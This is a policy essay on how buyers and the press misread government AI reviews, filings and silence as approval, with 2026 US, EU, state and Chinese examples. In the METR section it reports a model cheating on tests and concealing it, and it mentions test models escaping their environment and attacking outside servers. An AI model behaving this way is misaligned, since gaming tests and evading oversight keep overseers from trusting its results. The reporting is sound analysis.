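The most relevant disclaimer for investors appears on the front of a prospectus and states that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. Companies have printed versions of it for decades, but no published experiment seems to have tested it. The nearest evidence concerns mutual fund advertisements, which must warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha found that this warning did not reduce people's reliance on past returns. A stronger warning that high returns generally don't last worked much better.

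The successful wordings, such as "High returns generally don't last," give readers a reason to expect less from the fund they are considering. "Past performance does not guarantee future results" is true of every fund, including the good ones, so readers can agree with it without changing what they expect from this one. The supplement disclaimer and the prospectus statement have the same weakness, because they report what an agency has not done and leave readers to work out why that should matter.

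Teaching people how the law works may also help. In another experiment, people who learned how the government regulates supplements rated them as less safe and less effective than a control group did. Such a lesson is hard to fit on a bottle, and it could make people too suspicious of sound products. The aim should be an accurate estimate of the risk, but few of these experiments had a correct answer to compare people's estimates with.

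### What is known about AI

Nobody appears to have published a survey measuring how many people think the government tests or approves AI models. Polls about AI and government mostly ask what people want officials to do rather than what they think officials already do.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues studied an existing Swiss label for trustworthy digital services through 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people whose makeup matched the census. The label raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, particularly where the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy but was less useful for showing whether the system performed well.

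A certification label is an affirmative statement by someone who checked the product against a list of criteria, so the study is weak evidence about how people interpret silence. It also measured whether trust rose, not whether it rose by the right amount. People may trust such labels too readily. When Consumer Reports asked people who had taken supplements which marks they look for when shopping, 14 percent chose a seal from "Test Labs USA", an organization that Consumer Reports had made up. The same share chose the real seal of the US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines and supplements. Some respondents were probably just ticking boxes, but an official-sounding mark can apparently attract trust even when no one has tested anything.

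### An experiment on government testing

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show people a short news article about a new AI model that hospitals are considering, and assign each reader at random to one of five versions:

- The article does not mention the government.
- A government body had access to the model for 30 days before release. The article reports no result.
- The same, with an added sentence saying that government access is not approval.
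- The same as the second version, with an added explanation that officials tested only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and did not consider whether it gives safe medical advice.
- The government body tested the model's medical advice and published a finding that it met a stated standard.

Readers would then say whether the government had found the model safe, whether it could have stopped the release, and how likely the model was to give dangerous medical advice. Comparing the first two groups would show how much reassurance people take from a test with no reported result. If the second and fifth groups gave similar answers, people would be treating silence as a finding. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether a legal disclaimer or a description of the gap does more to correct readers. The research on drugs and mutual funds suggests the description would work better.

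The sample would have to be fairly large. If 30 percent of one group believed the government had found the model safe, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. To detect a difference of five points, they would need nearly 1,400 in each, or about 7,000 altogether.

The article experiment could show that one wording reassures people more than another, but not which group is right. To test that, researchers could borrow from Jin and colleagues and run a game with a known answer. Participants would learn the starting risk and the narrow review's objection rates from the earlier worked example, then estimate the chance that a model is unsafe if the reviewers stayed silent. They would earn a bonus for accuracy. The correct answer is about 8.6 percent, so someone who answers 2 percent trusts the silence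 too much.

Each participant could also pay for a private check before deciding whether to use a model. This would measure whether people skip a worthwhile check when they hear about a weak review, which matters more than what they say about their trust. Half of the participants could learn after each round whether the model was unsafe, to test whether feedback makes them more careful, as it did the receivers in the secret-number game. Recruiting hospital purchasing staff as well as members of the public would be worthwhile, because the staff would decide whether to keep the hospital's own tests.

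## How developers, the press and buyers read government testing of AI models

Researchers have not yet run such an experiment, but in July 2026 news outlets published articles much like its second version. They reported that a government body had tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI would now release it to everyone, but they did not report what the tests found.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, had already given the public a comparison for such tests. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying on May 6, while the administration was still considering an order on AI security, that new models should reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Hassett was describing a possible plan, and the order that President Trump signed four weeks later does not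 require anyone to prove a model safe before releasing it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports the retreat in its title.

The comparison to the FDA continued after the plan ended. In July the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) wrote that the White House had not formally introduced an "FDA for AI" but "might have done so in practice". By then the government had forced one company's models off the market and asked another to hold its model back.

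### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the AI company Anthropic a directive and gave it ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had never before used the export-control power behind the directive to restrict access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's reviews.

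Mythos 5 returned first, but only for "trusted partners" that government agencies had picked. On June 30 the bureau lifted the controls on both models. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. The Cato Institute complained that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

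The episode probably changed how people read the government's silence about later models. Before June 12, officials had not forced a model off the market, so it meant little when they let one through. Afterward, a developer or reporter could reasonably assume that officials would act quickly against a model they disliked, so doing nothing looked more like a decision.

Officials' silence about a model is evidence of safety only if they object to models for being dangerous, and Adam Conner doubts that outsiders can trust them to do so. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Conner points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. Conner accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have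 imposed them too. But if officials sometimes object to a company rather than to its model, their silence about a rival's model is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first offer the model to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman also discussed the model that day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who, according to a source, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

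Altman said in a memo the next day that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" until the wider release, The Information reported. The preview opened on June 26 to around 20 organizations, which OpenAI did not name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. They were still there on July 7, when Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the company had its "green light". Late that night OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9, and it did. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he praised the government's technical abilities.

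The mention of "many changes" is the most informative public statement about the review, and it suggests that officials examined the model closely enough to ask for something. But an outsider couldn't tell whether they had found a serious weakness or asked for small adjustments, or whether the changes were to the model itself or only to its safeguards.

### "Approved", "cleared" and "signed off"

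Other outlets soon described the "green light" in more official language. Quartz wrote that the administration had "approved a broad rollout". Holmberg (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, that the White House had "cleared the launch". Both credited Axios, which had confirmed the news with one unnamed source. A reader of all three might have thought that three newsrooms had confirmed it independently.

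The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026), which credited CNBC for its account of the release, described GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model "cleared for release through a federal review". It also used the word "approval". Clearance and approval are different FDA decisions based on different evidence, but these articles use both words to mean that OpenAI could go ahead.

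A White House official disputed all of these terms, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Axios added the statement to its story. Neither DW's article nor The Next Web's mentions it, so many readers probably saw the claim of approval without the denial.

OpenAI's announcement of the preview, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was more careful than the press coverage. The company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting access "at their request". It did not name the agency that had seen the model or cite any government test result. It called the limited preview a "short-term step" and argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

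The company was less consistent about who chose the customers. Its post didn't mention government approval, and said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company told Fortune the same day that customers needed the government's approval, and that in practice OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. Altman's memo to staff matches what the company told Fortune.

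### Whether OpenAI needed permission

One interpretation is that the press mistook a voluntary test for a licence. The order does not authorize licensing. As Just Security explained, the administration could not have created a licensing system without an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to license models without that authority.

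This view explains why nobody has produced a document that approves GPT-5.6. It also fits OpenAI's description of its position as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. If the view is right, the reporters made the same mistake as those who wrote that the FDA had approved cultivated chicken, when the agency had only finished a consultation.

It does not explain why OpenAI held back a product it wanted to sell. Altman wrote publicly that the limited preview was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. If OpenAI had believed the decision was entirely its own, it would have had little reason to give up two weeks of sales or to keep its engineers in Washington until officials were satisfied.

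Critics from different political camps explain this by arguing that OpenAI did need permission in practice. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created a licensing system "but together they amount to one". The controls on Anthropic showed OpenAI what could happen to a company that released a powerful model without the government's consent, so a request was enough to make OpenAI comply. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day the preview opened. Its author had called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it, and took the events of June as confirmation.

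A company can ask a judge to strike down an unlawful order, but OpenAI had received only a request. If it complied, it would have no order to challenge, and if it refused, the Commerce Department might have used export controls, which do have a basis in statute. An informal system like this could last a long time without a court ruling on it.

Still, the evidence for a threat is circumstantial. No one has reported that an official warned OpenAI of export controls, and the company was already cooperating before the directive to Anthropic. It may have wanted the government's goodwill for other reasons, or shared some of the government's concern about releasing a model good at hacking. Conner also treats the "green light" report as formalizing a practice of government approval. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a phrase that came from one unnamed source and that the White House denied.

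An index of government records that came to light in the autumn supports the critics on one point. The government gave the index to Protect Democracy but refused to release the records themselves. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of them are messages from officials to AI companies identifying the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview opened. Bot Mutiny is a small site and the index does not name the models, but officials seem to have told companies in writing which customers could have a model early. That is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that the companies alone decide the scope of a release.

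On balance, the official was right that the law did not require permission, but the claim that none was "granted" is much more doubtful. During the preview, at least, OpenAI acted as if it needed consent, and it had good reason to. One preview does not show that every developer must now get the same consent, and officials may have been improvising until the framework was ready.

Neither interpretation implies that the government found GPT-5.6 safe. If the press was wrong, there was no approval to rely on. If the critics are right, the government did approve the model, but by an unknown standard, so a customer can conclude mainly that officials stopped objecting. The Foundation for American Innovation said that even the administration did not seem to know what safety practices would satisfy it.

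The word "approved" has spread even to people who want to discredit the process. Protect Democracy complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the public does not know how the White House decides "which models are approved for release". The group uses the word to accuse officials of taking too much power, but a reader choosing a model might find it reassuring.

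### What OpenAI and METR published about the tests

Developers usually describe their testing in a "system card", a long report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has separate sections on two sets of tests by UK AISI. One covers alignment, roughly whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. The other covers monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehavior by watching the model. Both are classed as research on "undermining safeguards". The tests provide little information about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which the card covers elsewhere.

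OpenAI also used outside testers to support a broader claim about its safeguards. In the web version of the card, it wrote that the safeguard testing was "more intensive than for any earlier release", and that experts and external testers had looked for gaps in diverse ways. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for ways around the safeguards. These details show how much effort went into testing, but not the detection rate.

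OpenAI reported that in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not complete an attack by itself. The model therefore fell below the company's own "Critical" level for cyber risk. In the launch post, OpenAI said that such thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gave this as a reason for the phased release.

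METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published its own report on the day the preview opened. It tried to estimate the model's "time horizon": the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. The attempt went badly, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model, cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how the testers counted such attempts:

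| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tests can measure reliably |

METR wrote that none of these numbers was a robust measurement of the model's abilities, but still concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its opinion was only partly independent of the company's own testing.

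The report opens with a note on independence, which says that METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In a footnote, METR said this review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore wrote that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". This disclaimer is clearer than the FDA's statement that it "has not affirmed the GRAS status" of an ingredient, and METR also gives its reason.

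GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehavior. METR was reassured that OpenAI detected this and told METR about it, because a company that notices these faults would probably notice worse ones too. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to avoid detection rather than become better behaved. In the earlier formula, the detection rate could fall as models improve. METR wrote that a traditional test before release cannot settle which has happened, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

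Journalists and customers can at least read METR's caveats. Transformer put the main one in its headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

### The missing government report

CAISI's review probably influenced the release more than METR's did, but unlike METR's, it has no public report. NIST's list of the center's work includes entries on three Chinese models from 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) but none on GPT-5.6. An American hospital can therefore read more about its government's assessments of Chinese models than about its assessment of the American model the hospital is more likely to buy.

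In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In August Representative Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department asking why officials had taken these steps and why they had blocked the center's assessments.

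A published report could have stated what CAISI did not test. METR includes its disclaimers in the document that people quote, so even a careless reader might see them. In the only official caveat about GPT-5.6, the White House denied that anyone gave permission but did not mention the limits of the tests.

Other developers can now mention government access in the same way. On July 21, Google said it had made its model 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release, as Forlini noted. The statement may be accurate, but customers cannot learn from it whether officials tested the model or what they thought of it.

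### What a bank could learn from a federal test

In August 2026, the payments trade outlet PYMNTS predicted in *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* that banks and other regulated companies could soon treat the federal tests as "something closer to a seal of inspection". Banks, insurers and government contractors already ask their technology suppliers for security reviews and compliance certificates, and they could easily add a federal assessment to the list. The law firm Taft similarly suggested in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that participation may become an industry norm and that the government's benchmarks may shape procurement standards.

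These are still forecasts, as no published procurement rule, contract or insurance policy seems to give credit for a federal review. The nearest thing is an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the agreement will support the evaluation of AI models when agencies buy them. The buyer then has testers working for it and can presumably see their results, which a private bank cannot.

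Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that customers will not know which tests officials ran or what counted as passing. PYMNTS advised banks to ask suppliers whether a model had gone through the assessment, what findings they could share, and whether a major upgrade would trigger another review. It also advised them to check that the government had tested the version on sale. That check matters because OpenAI made its "many changes" during the review, so the model or its safeguards must have differed at the end from what officials first saw.

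A full federal test might measure how well a model can break into computers in general, but it would not cover what happens when a particular bank connects the model to customer records and payment systems. PYMNTS concluded that federal testing "won't replace a bank's own controls". A bank that dropped those controls because the government had tested the model would repeat the hospital's mistake in the earlier example.

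Buyers who prefer models that the government has reviewed could also end up with riskier ones. The framework covers models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to people who described it for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. A bank that bought only reviewed models would therefore be choosing among those officials consider most dangerous, even though a weaker model might do the job with less risk.

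The absence of a review is just as easy to misread. In early August the framework excluded models with open weights, so the lack of a federal test did not mean that such a model had failed one or that its developer had avoided one. Later that month, officials were reportedly preparing to include the most capable open models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift*. The article predicts that banks will ask first whether a model was eligible for review, then whether its developer submitted it, and then what changed afterward. Asking about eligibility first would keep a bank from treating an ineligible model as suspicious.

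A bank might also care about the government's view because it wants a model to stay available, which has little to do with safety. In June, Anthropic's customers found out that officials could switch off an important supplier without warning. The shutdown lasted nineteen days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A sign that officials are content with a model is some evidence that it will stay available, and a bank could sensibly pay more for that. But the evidence is limited even here, because Fable 5 was already open to the public when the Commerce Department acted.

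### The unpublished framework

The White House had its framework ready by the deadline in early August 2026. On August 4, officials reviewed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The administration did not plan to show the framework to anyone else. A White House official told Axios that the fact that things were unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone."

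Parts of the draft leaked. Officials from several agencies would take part in a review of up to 30 days. The models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. That would make a test more relevant to customers. But the draft did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, so even a company that had read it might not know whether its next model was covered.

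Forlini reported that Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* pointed out, so they were competing against companies that knew the rules.

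Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus described these records as revealing the framework only "very partly". On October 30 the government refused to release the remaining 30 records, which total 60 pages and include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.

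The government cited the exemption for national security secrets as one of its grounds for withholding the framework. This seems inconsistent with August, when the official had spoken of the framework as unclassified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the benchmark questions could train its model to do well on them, and the questions might also help hackers. The government says the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. These reasons don't obviously apply to the basic procedure, such as how long a review lasts and how it ends. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

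The secrecy also makes it harder for other testers to decide what to work on. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Protect Democracy argues that outside evaluators cannot know whether the government's review would test for a failure like this. They may wrongly assume that it does and leave the failure untested, or they may waste effort repeating the government's work.

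Customers also have trouble interpreting a supplier's silence. A bank that asks for the findings of a federal review and gets none would normally have good reason to suspect a bad result, just as the receiver in the secret-number game described earlier had good reason to suspect a low number when shown none. But because the government's benchmarks are classified, suppliers can reply that they are not free to discuss their results, whether excellent or terrible.

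## AI laws that require filing or notice, and what a filing proves

A developer can decline the American reviews under Executive Order 14409, but to sell a powerful model in the European Union, California or China, it has to file or publish documents. A bank that cannot get the results of a classified test could ask its supplier for those documents instead. How useful they are depends on what the developer files and when, what the authority must do in response, and whether the law states that neither a filing nor an official's silence is approval.

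### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the developer learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished.

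The notification has to show that the model meets the condition, usually by estimating the computing power used to train it. It therefore proves that the model is large, but it doesn't have to include evidence that the model is safe. Article 52 has no waiting period and no clause stating that notification is not approval. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but this does not mean it recommends them.

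A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The extra duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument and tells the developer, so silence works against the developer. Acceptance would be a finding about the model that the developer could fairly cite. But the Commission can reverse its decision if the developer's information was misleading or the facts change substantially.

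### What signatories of the EU Code send

Developers submit the evidence about safety separately. The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and most have signed a voluntary code that describes how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

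A signatory first writes a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch, and then has five business days to give the Office an unredacted copy. If the company used all the time allowed, the Office would see the framework about a week before launch.

The company also writes a Model Report explaining why it judges a particular model's risks acceptable. The report is due by the day the model goes on the European market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report by that day and the full one up to 15 business days later. A model launched on Thursday, October 1 could be on sale for three weeks before the Office received the full report on October 22.

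The Code does not require the Office to reply to either document. Unlike the food-packaging rule, it has no waiting period in which officials could stop a sale, so a buyer can't infer that anyone at the Office has read the report just because the model is on the European market.

The reports themselves may be quite informative. A company must include any available reports from independent evaluators, or justify not using an independent evaluator. It must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. But customers may see only a summary, and the company has to publish even that only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

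Several statements in the Code limit what people may infer from a filing, and two of them protect the company. Reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", and including an outside evaluator's report does not mean that the company endorses it. Another statement limits the company's own claims, since adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. This is a partial non-approval clause, and it does not mention the Office's silence. The Code also doesn't restrict how companies advertise their filings.

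### What signing the Code counts for

To sign, a senior executive completes a form and a staff member emails it to the AI Office. The Commission publicly lists signatories that agree to be named, and signatories can withdraw at any time, according to its *General FAQ*. The Office does not have to examine a company's models before the company signs.

Signing the Code does bring a practical benefit. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, while other developers must show compliance with the Act by other means and may receive more requests for information and testing. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, so signing may reduce a penalty, but it is not a defense against one. Once official technical standards exist, companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply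 with the Act. The Code does not create that presumption.

The FAQ also promises signatories "increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders" for being open about their safety measures. This is partly reasonable, because a company that shows officials its reasoning has more to lose if that reasoning is bad. But signatories are open mainly with the Commission. A hospital that trusted a supplier more because it was on the list would be relying on documents that the hospital probably could not read in full.

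### Silence from the AI Office before and after August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It also promised, in its questions and answers on the Code, not to reproach signatories that had yet to carry out all their commitments. A public penalty was therefore impossible whether or not a model was safe, so under the earlier formula, the absence of a penalty carried no information about its safety.

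Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 percent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission's testers potentially far better access than most outside evaluators get. They can ask for source code, the model's weights and the same access as the developer's own employees, and can make the developer switch off logging that would record what they do. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case.

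An authority with these powers is more likely to find a serious problem and act on it, so its silence should become stronger evidence that there is none. That depends on how often it uses the powers, and the Office prefers to start with private talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers available if the talks are not enough. Officials could therefore be raising serious objections with a developer without its customers knowing.

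The Commission also has no deadline for objecting, whereas the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to object to an application. A European developer that has heard nothing for six months therefore can't point to a date the Commission has missed. The Commission can impose a fine within five years of a breach, or of the end of the breach if it is a continuing one. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

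If the Commission opens a case and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a decision. That decision would not be a finding that the model is safe, though a company might want to quote it. The Commission can reopen the case if it relied on incomplete information or if the model's risks change significantly.

An outsider can learn little from a regulator's pause, as the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic shows. The break-in at Hugging Face was not the only such incident in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, and that a spokesperson said the Commission was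 still assessing the replies. A customer who saw no public action in November and concluded that the Commission was satisfied would have been guessing. If the Commission eventually drops the matter, it may do so on legal grounds, because the Act exempts research and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

### California

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, has been in force since January 2026 and relies mainly on publication. It requires a large developer to post on its website a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new model. The report summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

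No official has to approve the report. Under the same section, a developer that puts the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, "shall be deemed in compliance" with the relevant paragraph. That provision governs only where the information may appear. A developer could misuse the phrase in its sales material by describing itself as "deemed in compliance with California's AI safety law", which would present a rule about format as a judgment on its model.

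The state does receive some documents directly. A large developer must send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months by default. Developers send these summaries and their reports of critical safety incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer could truthfully tell a bank that it had filed its risk assessments with the state, but those assessments cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, not from the product the bank is buying.

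SB 53 has no clause stating that a filing is not approval. Its closest provision bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how it manages that risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that claimed California had certified its model as safe might well break this rule, but one that said only that it had filed its reports probably would not, even if customers took this as reassurance. Filing also gives no general protection in court, because the law adds to a developer's other legal duties and does not replace them.

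### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the act now resembles California's law. The main addition relevant here is a disclosure statement, and registration for it is already open.

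A large developer must file this statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, information about its owners. The company also pays a share of the department's costs. A filing proves that the company has given the state this information, not that the state has approved the model.

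The department also charters banks and licenses insurers and cryptocurrency businesses, after examining whether they are fit to operate. The phrase "registered with the New York Department of Financial Services" would therefore reassure many customers, who could easily misread it as approval. The FDA treats a similar claim about a device factory's registration as misbranding. The RAISE Act appears to have no equivalent rule and no non-approval clause, but its new office within the department can issue regulations and might still adopt one.

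Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the department within 72 hours. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, or may have failed to notice one.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit is better evidence than a filing because an outsider has examined something and reached a conclusion. Its value will depend on what the auditor checks. If auditors check whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily, and "independently audited under Illinois law" would still sound like a judgment on the model. No developer has had to produce such an audit yet, so it is unclear how companies will describe them or how much weight a court would give one.

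### China

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require the authorities to answer a filing. A company whose service can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file within ten working days of starting the service and include a report assessing its own algorithm. Within 30 working days, the authorities must either issue a filing number or explain why they have not. A company that receives a number must display it prominently on its website or app.

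Rules in force since August 2023 extended the filing duty, along with a security assessment, to public generative AI services of the same kind. In practice the authorities test a chatbot before its public launch, so this "filing" works more like a license. When Baidu and other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023, news reports described them as having government approval, and Chinese companies commonly announce that a model has "passed" its filing. Those descriptions are more accurate than most American headlines about GPT-5.6. But the review largely covers whether a chatbot produces illegal or politically forbidden content, and a model could do well on that and still give dangerous medical advice.

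The best-known Chinese disclaimer seems to come from the register of blockchain services, not the one for AI. When the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published its first list of blockchain services in 2019, it said that filing only recorded the service and did not endorse the company or its products. It also told companies not to use the filing for commercial purposes. It is less clear that this warning applies to AI. The warning also fits badly with a requirement to show the filing number to every customer, because a company that does so is already using the filing commercially to some extent.

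### Which filings are easiest to oversell

| Law | When the developer files | Required official response | Warning that filing is not approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Within two weeks of meeting the condition | None, unless the developer contests its status | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework before launch; Model Report by launch, or up to 15 business days later | None | Partial: adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance |
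| California SB 53 | Public report by launch; internal-use summaries usually every three months | No approval decision | None, but a ban on misleading statements about risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Before development, deployment or operation | No apparent approval decision | None apparent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Unclear | Unclear |
| China, algorithm filing | Within ten working days of starting the service | Filing number or reasons for refusal within 30 working days | Given for blockchain services; unclear for AI |

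China's system makes it easiest for a company to present a filing as a safety finding. The company gets an official number, must display it, and, if the product is a chatbot, can truthfully say that the authorities tested it. A customer would have to know what the tests covered to see that this falls short of a safety finding.

Among the Western laws, New York's may be the easiest to exploit at first, since its disclosure statement combines a respected regulator's name with almost no information about safety. Illinois's audits could become easier to exploit after 2028, because "audited" is a stronger word than "registered". A signature on the EU Code is also easy to advertise, and the Commission has already told people that signatories deserve more trust. California's law gives a company less to advertise, because its main safety documents appear on the developer's own website, where customers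 can read them, and no official signs them.

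## Ways to design AI review so that silence does not certify safety

Buyers misread filings and reviews partly because nobody tells them how a review ended or what officials looked at. A government designing a review can prevent some of this by deciding what officials must do on the last day and what the developer may say afterward.

### Four ways a review could end

Suppose a developer gives a government body access to a new model on March 1 and plans to release it on March 31. Officials could review the model in private talks and publish no result. The law could instead require 30 days' notice and let the release go ahead if officials don't object. Officials could also publish their findings without ruling on the release, or the law could forbid the release until they approve it.

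| Design | What the developer could truthfully say the day after | What a buyer would probably infer | Who would take the blame after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
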